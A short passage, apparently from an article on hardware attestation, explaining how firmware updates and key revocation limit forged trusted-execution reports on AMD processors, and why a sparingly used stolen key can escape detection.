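### Updates and revocation

The seller can insist on the latest firmware, which helps against flaws that AMD has fixed, such as StackWarp. Updates don't stop the attacks on memory, since the machines in the TEE.fail experiment were already up to date. On a Milan processor, the seller can't rely on the reported version, because an owner with the root seed can sign a report for whichever version the seller demands. The safest response is to refuse all reports from that generation, although this also excludes honest owners.

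A chip maker can revoke a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft, so the thief has good reason to use the key sparingly. A workshop that forged one report a year to save $15,000 on a machine would leave few traces, and the seller might never learn that the report was false. Under TEE Anchor, the organisation that certified a processor can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker, but it also has to know that something is wrong.
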